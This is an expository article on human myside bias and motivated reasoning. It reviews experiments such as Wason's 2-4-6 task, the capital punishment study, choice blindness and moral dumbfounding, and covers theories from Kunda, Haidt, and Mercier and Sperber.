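# Myside bias and motivated reasoning: whether people reason to justify what they already believe, and what corrects it

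## What myside bias and motivated reasoning are

Myside bias is the tendency to search for, judge and produce evidence and arguments in ways that favour a position one already holds. Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Psychologists often treat both as forms of confirmation bias, an older and broader term for favouring whatever fits a belief or hypothesis, including one in which the person has no stake. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that once the human understanding has settled on something, it draws everything else in to support it. Experiments on the subject began in the 1950s, and psychologists, economists and philosophers still disagree about what they show.

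An example shows how confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and myside bias differ. A man sleeps badly, and a friend suggests that his afternoon coffee is the cause. Suppose he has no opinion and does not much care. He shows confirmation bias if he checks the idea by recalling bad nights that followed a coffee and never asks how he slept on days without one. Suppose instead that he loves coffee and hopes it is not the cause. He shows motivated reasoning if he searches for flaws in a study that blames caffeine but accepts a study that clears it after a glance at the headline. Finally, suppose he has reluctantly concluded that coffee is to blame and has told everyone so. He shows myside bias if he now collects facts for his view and finds an answer to every fact against it, even though he does not want the view to be true. The three usually occur together, which is a large part of why they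 are so hard to study separately.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, prefer "congeniality bias" and note that others call the same thing confirmation bias. Some authors use "motivated reasoning" broadly, holding that all reasoning is motivated because the wish to be right is also a motive. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, follow the usual narrower sense, in which the wish for a particular answer outweighs the wish for a correct one.

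### One-sided testing without a stake

In 1960 the British psychologist Peter Wason published the standard demonstration that confirmation bias can occur even when people have no wish for a particular answer to be true. He told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, which they were to find by proposing triples of their own. Wason told them whether each triple fitted, and they announced the rule when they felt sure of it. Many students guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and then proposed only triples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and were told yes each time. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six of the 29 students had it right at their first announcement. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because that triple breaks the guessed rule but obeys the real one.

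The students had no stake in a rule about numbers, so their one-sidedness must come from something other than desire. It is also less foolish than it first looks, because a test that one expects to succeed can still fail. If the real rule had been "increasing numbers below ten", which 2, 4, 6 also obeys, a student who proposed 8, 10, 12 would have heard no and had to revise the guess. Testing only cases that fit a guess goes wrong when the guess is narrower than the real rule, because every such case then gets a yes. Hart and colleagues leave studies of this habit out of their analysis because asking a question that fits one's guess is not the same as choosing agreeable information. Someone who asks a stranger "Do you enjoy parties?" to find out whether they are an extravert may well hear no.

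### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Where a person does have a stake, the standard account is still the one that Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, set out in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). In the 1970s, critics of the idea had pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions without wanting them, because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. No existing experiment could rule this out. Kunda thought the dispute could not be settled because researchers had neglected the mechanism. On her account, a wish affects belief indirectly, by influencing which memories a person retrieves, which rules of inference they apply and how they weigh what they find. The person then reaches the conclusion through ordinary thinking.

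She distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and use the methods most likely to produce it.

The evidence she gathers on accuracy goals is mostly encouraging. In a simulated murder trial, people who expected to justify their verdict to others relied less on whatever they had heard first. In other experiments, people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. This expectation helped only when experimenters announced it before people saw the information, which suggests that wanting to be right changes how people take in information, not just how cautiously they phrase their answers. But people also need to have a better method available and recognise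 it as better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify a prediction about someone thought harder but did worse, giving more weight than others did to irrelevant details about that person.

The effects of directional goals are harder to notice. Kunda's example is a student who wants to believe they will do well academically. The student recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may also construct a theory of why people with their personality tend to do well. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe how people do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they could have argued for the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to believe it.

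In Kunda's theory, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that looks reasonable, one that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". When they cannot, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. Popular accounts tend to omit this limit. The theory therefore predicts that wishes influence belief most where the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and least where a strong argument points the other way.

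Kunda counted any wish or preference about the outcome as a directional goal. Hutmacher and colleagues report that researchers have not settled whether this definition is too broad. A coffee drinker may resist the news that coffee is unhealthy because it spoils a pleasure, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are. Some researchers think that only a threat to a person's self-image, as in the second case, sets off motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues also treat wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer as separate quantities, so someone can have both desires strongly at the same time.

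### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran one of the field's most influential experiments at Stanford, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They suspected that people with strong opinions accept evidence that supports their views at face value and look for faults in evidence that contradicts them. If so, two opposing groups that read the same mixed evidence should each think it supports their side and end up further apart.

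The appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure Lord, Ross and Lepper used. They surveyed 151 undergraduates in class on whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported them. They kept the 48 whose answers were strong and consistent, 24 supporters and 24 opponents. Each of these students then read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so each method had a welcome result for some readers and an unwelcome one for others.

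For each of the two studies in turn, the students first read a card that gave only the result and reported how far it had shifted their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method and criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had carried out the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining their ratings, and again reported how far their views had shifted.

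Supporters scored the pro-deterrence study 1.5 for quality and the anti-deterrence study −1.6. Opponents scored them −2.1 and −0.3, so they rated both studies negatively but were less critical of the one that agreed with them. Both groups showed biased assimilation, which means rating evidence as better made when its result supports what one believes or wants. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues interpreted this as polarisation, in which two sides move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

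In 2014 Guess and Coppock showed 118 people online a lightly updated version of the same materials. The ratings were close to those in the original study, and the self-reported shifts were, if anything, larger.

| Measure | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: pro-deterrence study minus anti-deterrence study | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |
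| Convincingness: the same difference | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.10 | −2.22 |
| Self-reported shift in attitude to the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.58 | −3.06 |
| Self-reported shift in belief that it deters | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.76 | −3.46 |

On that evidence the experiment replicates very well. The problem is in the lower half of the table, because Lord and colleagues asked students how much they thought their attitudes had changed instead of measuring them before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarisation in the changes people reported on capital punishment. But Guess and Coppock, reviewing five replications by other teams, write that none of those that compared attitudes before and after found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish two kinds of change that had both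 been called polarisation. Some people move from a moderate view to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao count as genuine polarisation. Others start out neutral and arrive at a moderate view, which looks more like making up one's mind. Genuine polarisation turned out to be "real but infrequent", which is compatible with people not moving apart on average.

Guess and Coppock's own objection is that everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of either study. Their larger experiment randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and people on both sides shifted slightly toward the evidence they read. Each report against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among people who started with extreme views, and by about 0.24 among the rest.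 Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less than beliefs about whether it deters crime.

People can rate a study poorly because it contradicts their beliefs and still move a little toward its conclusion, since they can think a study shoddy and still give it some weight. There was a hint of this in the original data. After reading only the bare results, both supporters and opponents reported shifting toward capital punishment when the result favored deterrence and away from it when the result did not. The two groups diverged only after reading the methods and criticisms, when supporters reported moving toward the death penalty even after the study that went against it.

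In *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (Hobart and William Smith Colleges, 2025), the psychologist Stephanie Anglin says that two studies with opposite findings give no one a reason to change their mind. In a 2019 paper and a replication published in 2025, Anglin and colleagues instead gave people strong evidence on questions such as capital punishment, gun control and whether video games cause aggression. People reported that their beliefs moved toward the evidence, often against their starting view, and in many cases the change was still there the next day. Biased ratings have appeared every time researchers have run the mixed-evidence experiment with its original materials, but it doesn't follow that opposing camps drift ever further apart.

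### Where the tilt can enter

Before judging a study, a person has to choose what to read, and afterwards they remember some of it and argue from it. Bias can enter at each of these stages. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate, exist for several of them.

People tend to look for information that supports their views. In the usual experiment, they state a view or make a decision and then choose from a list of articles, half of them congenial (supporting that view or decision) and half not. In a 1961 study, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more in child development and could then choose to hear a speech for either side. They overwhelmingly picked their own. Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found an average preference for congenial information of d = 0.36, where d is the difference between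 two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By their method of converting choices into d, that corresponds to odds of nearly two to one in favour of the congenial article when people had to pick one side. The University of Illinois News Bureau quotes Dolores Albarracín as saying of this result that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

The results of single experiments in the collection vary widely, from about −1.5, a marked preference for the opposing side, to above 3. The preference for one's own side was stronger when the topic touched people's values and weaker when they were confident, perhaps because a confident person has less to fear from the other side's case. It reversed when opposing information was useful for something people had to do. In a 1964 experiment, confident participants who expected to debate an issue chose more of the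 other side's material (d = −0.55), while those who expected to write in support of their own view chose more of their own (d = 0.32). Hart and colleagues count this as evidence for an accuracy motive. That seems generous, since a debater may read the other side's material to rebut it, not to find out who is right.

**Evaluation.** *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 American experiments with over 18,000 participants. In each experiment, two groups saw the same study or policy, and the experimenter changed only whether its result or sponsor suited the reader's politics, a design the paper calls matched information. In one, Democrats and Republicans read an identical welfare policy and liked it better when they believed their own party in Congress supported it. The average effect across the 51 experiments was r = 0.245, a correlation equivalent to a d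 of about 0.5 and so somewhat larger than the effect on search. It was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). But when Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website, each party's supporters thought the other party's supporters were substantially more biased.

One explanation for myside bias, which goes back to Lord and colleagues, is that people accept arguments that fit their beliefs with little scrutiny and examine conflicting ones more closely. Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to test this. Closer scrutiny usually finds faults, since most studies have some. The extra scrutiny isn't necessarily an error, because a surprising result may deserve a harder look. Ditto and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding studies that asked only for people's general attitudes, but they admit that they could not eliminate it.

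One way researchers measure myside bias is to ask people to write an essay or list reasons on a contested question, then count the arguments for each side. Students often leave counterarguments out of their essays. This doesn't necessarily show bias, because someone who thinks an essay should argue for one side will omit the other side on purpose, and may know its arguments well.

**Memory.** Kunda's theory relies heavily on selective recall, but the evidence for bias is weakest in memory. Alice Eagly led a 1999 meta-analysis of experiments on whether people remember information better when it agrees with their views. The average advantage was small, varied widely between experiments, and was smaller in the newer ones. But the experiments mostly tested memory for material that participants had just read, so they leave open whether someone like Kunda's student, searching a lifetime of grades,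 recalls selectively.

Researchers broadly accept that myside bias exists, at least in how people search for and evaluate evidence, but they disagree about three things. First, they disagree about whether reasons come before or after the judgement. Lord's students rated each study and then wrote an essay to explain the rating, and the procedure cannot show whether the essays describe what led to the rating or are post-hoc justification, meaning reasons found afterwards that did not produce the judgement. Second, they disagree about the cause. It could be a wish to reach a particular conclusion, a habit of mind suited to winning arguments, or a difference in prior belief, meaning how probable each person thought the claim was before reading. Ditto, Celniker and colleagues conclude in *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (2024) that both motives and beliefs contribute. Third, they disagree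 about what reduces the bias, which depends largely on its cause. Paying people for correct answers ought to help if they have been indulging a wish, but it should do little for people who sincerely believe their answers are already correct.

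## The view that reasons are found after the judgement

The reasons people give for a judgement, such as those in the essays Lord's students wrote, may not show how they reached it. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that on moral questions people usually reach a verdict quickly and without conscious steps, and start reasoning afterwards, when they have to explain it to someone. If he is right, myside bias is easy to understand, because people who already have a conclusion when they start looking for reasons will look for ones that support it.

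Haidt was arguing against the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work had shaped the psychology of morality since the 1960s. Kohlberg told people about a man named Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife, and ranked their answers by the sophistication of their reasons. This method is based on the assumption that people's reasons led to their verdicts.

### The social intuitionist model

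Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgement of good or bad that appears in the mind suddenly, without awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort, and the person doing it can observe at least some of its steps. He counts both as forms of cognition, so the distinction is not between emotion and thought.

Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links, which gossip can illustrate. Suppose a woman tells a friend that Robert has treated her badly. The friend feels at once that Robert is in the wrong, with no sense of having worked it out. This is the first link, from intuition to judgement. If someone asks her why, she looks for arguments to support that verdict, which is the second link, post-hoc reasoning. She may then use those arguments to change other people's minds, which is the third, reasoned persuasion. Haidt thinks such persuasion rarely works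 by logic, and that an argument succeeds when it gets the listener to see the act differently and so triggers a new intuition. The fourth link, social persuasion, needs no arguments, because the woman's friends tend to condemn Robert simply because she does.

These four links form the core of the model, and two more allow private thought to change a verdict. In the first of these, a person overrides an intuition by force of logic. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. He thinks the old intuition often persists beneath the new opinion. In the second, private reflection, thinking about a case sets off a new intuition that conflicts with the first. The friend might imagine the quarrel from Robert's side and feel for him too.

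Moral reasoning still has a role in the model, but mostly between people. Haidt says he is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions can produce disastrous public policy. He presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgement.

Haidt's model overlaps with Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning. He relies on her evidence that people search memory one-sidedly, and adds that they often stop at the first explanation that is consistent with what they already believe. But a gut reaction is different from a wish, since someone can find an act repellent while wishing they did not. On Haidt's account, they will still look for reasons to condemn it. Kunda's evidence also applies imperfectly to moral judgement. *Moral judgment as information processing*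 points out that most research on motivated reasoning concerns judgements about oneself, such as how clever or healthy one is, whereas people usually make moral judgements about others and have no direct stake in them.

Haidt had some evidence from moral psychology itself. In a 1993 study, he and two colleagues told Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody had been hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their discomfort at the thought of watching an act predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. Research on children points the same way. Young children often say an act is wrong because the person who did it will be punished. But children of that age also say hitting is wrong when no punishment follows, and even when an adult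 orders it, so they cannot be judging acts by whether they are punished.

### People who misreport why they chose

Haidt's account requires that people can sincerely give reasons that did not produce their judgement. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had already collected evidence of this. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked to explain a choice, people pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would, so they are right only when the real cause is obvious.

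In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by took part in an apparent consumer survey, examining four pairs of nylon stockings and saying which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether it had influenced them, nearly all said no, often with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson had discovered the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the clothes.

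People also mistake the effects of a judgement for its causes. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm, and in the other he was cold and intolerant of his students. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These features barely differed between the versions, so whether the students liked him must have changed how they saw them. Yet those who saw the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

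In another study, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. When the other students saw the description afterwards, they predicted nearly the same effect. The students who had read it as part of the extract judged its effect no better than those who were guessing, which suggests that both groups were relying on a general idea of what moves people.

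Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. The influences they studied may also have been only one cause among several, so a participant who named another cause may have been right about it. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people cannot report, and that several of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed one of these studies, by Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that people did have access to what had influenced them, and they thought researchers should ask when people have such access rather than whether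 they have it.

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which individuals it influenced. Some of the people who picked the pair on the right would have picked it in any position, so they were correct when they denied that position had affected their choice.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) described an experiment in which people gave reasons that could not be the real ones. At Lund University in Sweden, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than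 26% when the researchers included everyone who later said that something had seemed wrong. People missed the swap as often when the two faces looked very different as when they looked alike.

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as emotional, detailed and confident as the rest. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so that feature cannot have led to their original choice. Others said they liked the woman's smile when the photograph in front of them showed a solemn face, so some memory of the real choice survived. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented it as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had lacked.

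Moral opinions might be harder to swap unnoticed than choices between strangers' faces, which matter little to most people. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Half rated general principles, and half rated current controversies such as government surveillance of email. A lightly glued slip of paper on the clipboard then came off and exposed new wording, so that someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read emails now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that had been reversed this way.

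Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings corrected the reversals more often, but about a third of the reversals went unnoticed even for answers at the ends of the scale. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than the others.

The same laboratory then tested political opinions. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, interviewed voters before the 2010 Swedish general election and altered their answers on issues such as petrol tax until the total favoured the opposing coalition. Almost all accepted the false total as their own. On a 100-millimetre scale of voting intention, the group with altered answers moved an average of 15.9 millimetres toward the other side, compared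 with 1.7 in the control group. One in ten switched coalitions, and 19% went from supporting one to being undecided. The paper's figure of 48% open to changing sides also includes people who were undecided at the start.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, on the streets of Buenos Aires and online.

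| Study | What the experimenters altered | People given altered answers | Alterations that participants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Choices between faces | 120 | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral opinions | 160 | 41% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Political opinions, Sweden | 113 | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, 2017, street | Political opinions, Argentina | 56 | 40% |
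| Rieznik and colleagues, 2017, online | Political opinions, Argentina | 2,472 | 45% |

Argentine voters also missed many of the changes to their answers, but the changes had no clear effect on how they planned to vote. None of those interviewed on the street switched candidate. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of a control group whose answers the researchers had not altered, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the street participants said afterwards that the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs. This fits Haidt's picture well, in which people keep their allegiance while their reasons for it change. The Swedish result fits it less well, since some voters there seem to have decided whom to support based on answers they thought they had given.

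Hall and colleagues pointed out that choice blindness also raises a problem for Haidt. If a gut feeling drives moral judgement, reading the opposite of one's own opinion ought to feel wrong, and more people should have noticed the reversal. Their results support the claim that people make up reasons afterwards, but also suggest that many of the opinions had no strong intuition behind them.

Perhaps more people noticed than said so. Rieznik and colleagues found that online participants who let an altered answer stand were still less confident in it, averaging 74 out of 100 against 80 for comparable unaltered answers. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested directly whether people notice. In two computer experiments, 64 people in total chose the more beautiful of two photographs or faces. Surprise widens the pupils, so the researchers measured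 pupil size when the rejected picture appeared in place of the chosen one. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants reported them. Some participants also later identified swaps they had not reported at the time. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the change but hold back, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or do not care enough to object.

If people noticed the trick but kept quiet, many of their explanations were a way of being polite or playing along, and they reveal little about whether people normally know their own reasons. But a widened pupil shows only that something registered, perhaps without the person being aware of it. In the first experiment, only 11 participants contributed trials in which they never reported the trick, even afterwards, so the evidence is weakest for the people who matter most to this question. The participants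 in the park also seemed surprised when the experimenters revealed the trick, which would be unlikely if they had deliberately kept quiet. Choice blindness rates probably overstate how often people lose track of their choices, but the cases in which people argued at length for the opposite of their stated opinion still show how easily people find reasons.

### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding and then remember the contraception, or say that the pair will suffer emotionally, although in the story they don't. Many end with something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know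 it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues call this moral dumbfounding. He argues that if the reasons had produced the judgement, we would expect people to drop it when the reasons fail.

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described the original experiment in a 2000 manuscript that remained unpublished. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, students at the University of Virginia judged the incest story, a story about cannibalism and the Heinz dilemma. The researchers also invited them to drink juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to agree in writing to give up their souls after death. The researchers expected students to reason calmly about Heinz, but to reject the taboo acts and the two invitations without being able to say why.

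Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most of these people were not dumbfounded. Many did not believe the story's claim that the siblings' act was harmless, so to them the interviewer had not rebutted anything. Others thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. Once Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone who endorsed one of these reasons, almost no dumbfounded people remained. A person could also condemn the act as a reckless gamble even though it turned out well, because Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that it would.

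Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason someone offers does not show that one's judgement rests on it. A participant might accept the harm explanation because it is the first respectable one offered, as Haidt would predict. The researchers counted a reason only if participants had both endorsed it and stated it themselves, and in two of their three studies they also checked whether people applied it consistently. For example, someone who condemns the siblings for risking emotional harm should object to other risks of that kind. Few participants passed these tests, and some still admitted that they had no reason for their judgement.

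Much here depends on what counts as having a reason. Few everyday moral principles would pass a test of consistent application, so a principle that fails may still have influenced the judgement. Agreeing with a reason afterwards, however, does not show that it affected the judgement. The stricter test does show that some people keep a judgement while admitting they cannot justify it, though this seems considerably rarer than Haidt's account implied.

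Even then, *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers an explanation other than intuition of Haidt's kind. It suggests that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why, so they have had no practice in giving reasons. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example from January 2016, when a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating its arguments.

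### Whether reasoning can change a verdict

None of these experiments shows that reasoning never causes a judgement. Someone who misreports one influence on a choice may still have been influenced by other reasons they give. Most of the tasks also gave people little to reason about, since the stockings, for example, were identical. And asking people to justify a verdict they have just given doesn't reveal how they acquired the intuition behind it. Someone who gave up meat ten years ago after thinking hard about it may now feel disgust at a steak immediately, with no conscious steps, even though that earlier reasoning produced the disgust.

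Haidt's model does, however, predict that private reflection will rarely overturn a strong moral intuition. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this in two experiments in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. In the first, some people took the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas. The test is a short set of puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that people can catch with a quick check. Taking it first made people more willing to approve of harming one person to save several others, and those who resisted the tempting answers were the most willing.

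The second experiment used the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read either a weak or a strong argument in the siblings' defence. The weak one was that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. The strong one was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is no guide to a case where contraception rules children out. Some participants had to answer at once, and others had to think first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had time to think.

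Haidt accepts that other people's arguments can change minds, so the result counts against him only because of which argument worked. He thinks arguments succeed by setting off new feelings, and the argument about love seems better suited to that than the one from evolutionary biology. People seem to have followed the logic when they had time. But the finding depends on a statistical interaction in a single experiment, and such results often fail to replicate. It is better evidence that reflection can change a moral judgement than of how often it does so outside the laboratory.

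### Whether rationalising is useful

Fiery Cushman (2020) argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* that people learn something by justifying their actions after the fact, whereas Haidt's comparison of such a person to a lawyer defending a client suggests that the justification serves only to win. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms rather than from calculating what would be best. These influences often carry useful information, because experience, evolution or earlier generations shaped them. When people invent a belief that would have made their action sensible, and then adopt it, they turn some of that information into a form they can reason with.

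Suppose a walker crosses the road to avoid a dog without thinking about it, then explains that the dog looked dangerous. That may not be why they crossed, since they were acting on a learned flinch. But the dog may well be dangerous, and now that the walker believes it is, they can warn a neighbour or take another route tomorrow. Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction for this reason. In morality, too, a person who feels that an act is wrong and tries out principles that would explain the feeling may arrive at one worth having.

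The method works only when the original impulse was a response to something real. Someone who picks the stockings on the right and decides that they are better made has formed a false belief. People in choice blindness experiments can do worse, because they draw conclusions from a choice they never made. Grassi and colleagues cite earlier reports that this kind of false feedback changes people's later preferences. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical study of everyday confabulation, the explanations people give for condemning Julie and Mark do similar harm, because one ill-grounded claim leads them to adopt others.

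Cushman can reply that the habit is useful on average, even if it fails in experiments designed to make it fail. Those experiments cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on how often people's unreasoned impulses are sound. The reply is strongest for the flinch at the dog, where experience would soon correct a bad habit, and weakest for moral and political opinions, where someone can hold a mistaken view for life without such feedback. People also tend to invent their reasons for these opinions for an audience, and will favour reasons that sound good to others over those that best explain their own reaction. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved to persuade an audience.

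## The view that reasoning evolved for arguing with others

Haidt's comparison of a person giving reasons to a lawyer defending a client was mainly about morality. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber make a similar claim about reasoning in general and offer an evolutionary explanation. They argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments that others produce, and they call this the argumentative theory of reasoning. The traditional view, which they trace back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning exists to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions, largely by correcting their intuitions. Mercier and Sperber disagree because people who reason about an intuition usually end up defending it.

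### What reasons are for

Mercier and Sperber count a person as reasoning only when they have in mind both a conclusion and a reason to accept it. People draw most of their conclusions without knowing how, as when someone hears a friend's voice and realises that she is upset. Mercier and Sperber call this inference.

Mercier and Sperber use "function" in its biological sense, to mean an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have more than one function. Human feet allow people to run and walk, but their shape suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. Mercier and Sperber argue in the same way that the strengths and weaknesses of human reasoning make it better suited to arguing with others than to thinking alone.

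The theory starts from the problem that people learn a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers can lie or be mistaken. Listeners therefore check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this epistemic vigilance. It protects listeners, but it also leads them to reject true and useful information when it surprises them and they have no special reason to trust the speaker.

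Arguments help with this problem. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that the stream is unsafe to drink from. He has drunk from it for years and does not believe her. She tells him that a dead sheep is lying in the water upstream. He can go and look, and he already believes that carcasses foul water, so if he finds the sheep it would be inconsistent of him to keep drinking. She has got her warning across without needing him to trust her.

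In their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber added a second function, justification. People give reasons for what they have done to protect their reputations and show others what to expect of them, and listeners use those reasons to decide whom to trust. Mercier and Sperber think that these reasons are usually not what caused the action, which fits the evidence from the stocking study and choice blindness. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, calls them "advertised" reasons, because people present them as good reasons whether or not they are good or had any influence.

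### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

If reasoning evolved for persuasion, people should show myside bias when they produce arguments, because a speaker who wants to convince someone needs arguments for their own side and has little use for arguments against it. On this theory, the bias favours a person's own position, not confirmation in general, so people should be good at finding counterexamples to claims they reject.

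Some evidence for this view comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show 4, E, 7 and K, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10% of people get this right, and many choose E and 4. In 2002, Dawson and colleagues used rules of the form "all members of this group have this trait". When the rule attributed a bad trait to the participants' own group, more than half chose the right cards, compared with under 20% in every other condition.

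These participants wanted the rule to be false, so the result also fits Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning. A 2005 experiment by Cowley and Byrne supports the argumentative theory more specifically. People in it seemed more willing to look for counterexamples to a hypothesis, and to give it up, when someone else had proposed it.

The theory also predicts that people will put little effort into their arguments. A speaker cannot easily know in advance which objections a listener will raise, so it is more efficient to start with the first argument that comes to mind. If it works, the speaker doesn't need a better one, and if it fails, the listener's objection shows what needs fixing. Mercier and Sperber (2019, *Replies to Critics*) think children learn this way that "because I want it" is a poor argument for grabbing a sibling's toy.

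This may explain some discouraging results from the 1980s and 1990s. In separate studies, David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn asked people to think about a question, such as what causes school failure, and then defend their views to an experimenter. Most gave superficial arguments and did not anticipate objections. But the experimenter never challenged them, so they had no need to do better. When Kuhn and colleagues later had people debate a topic, their arguments improved.

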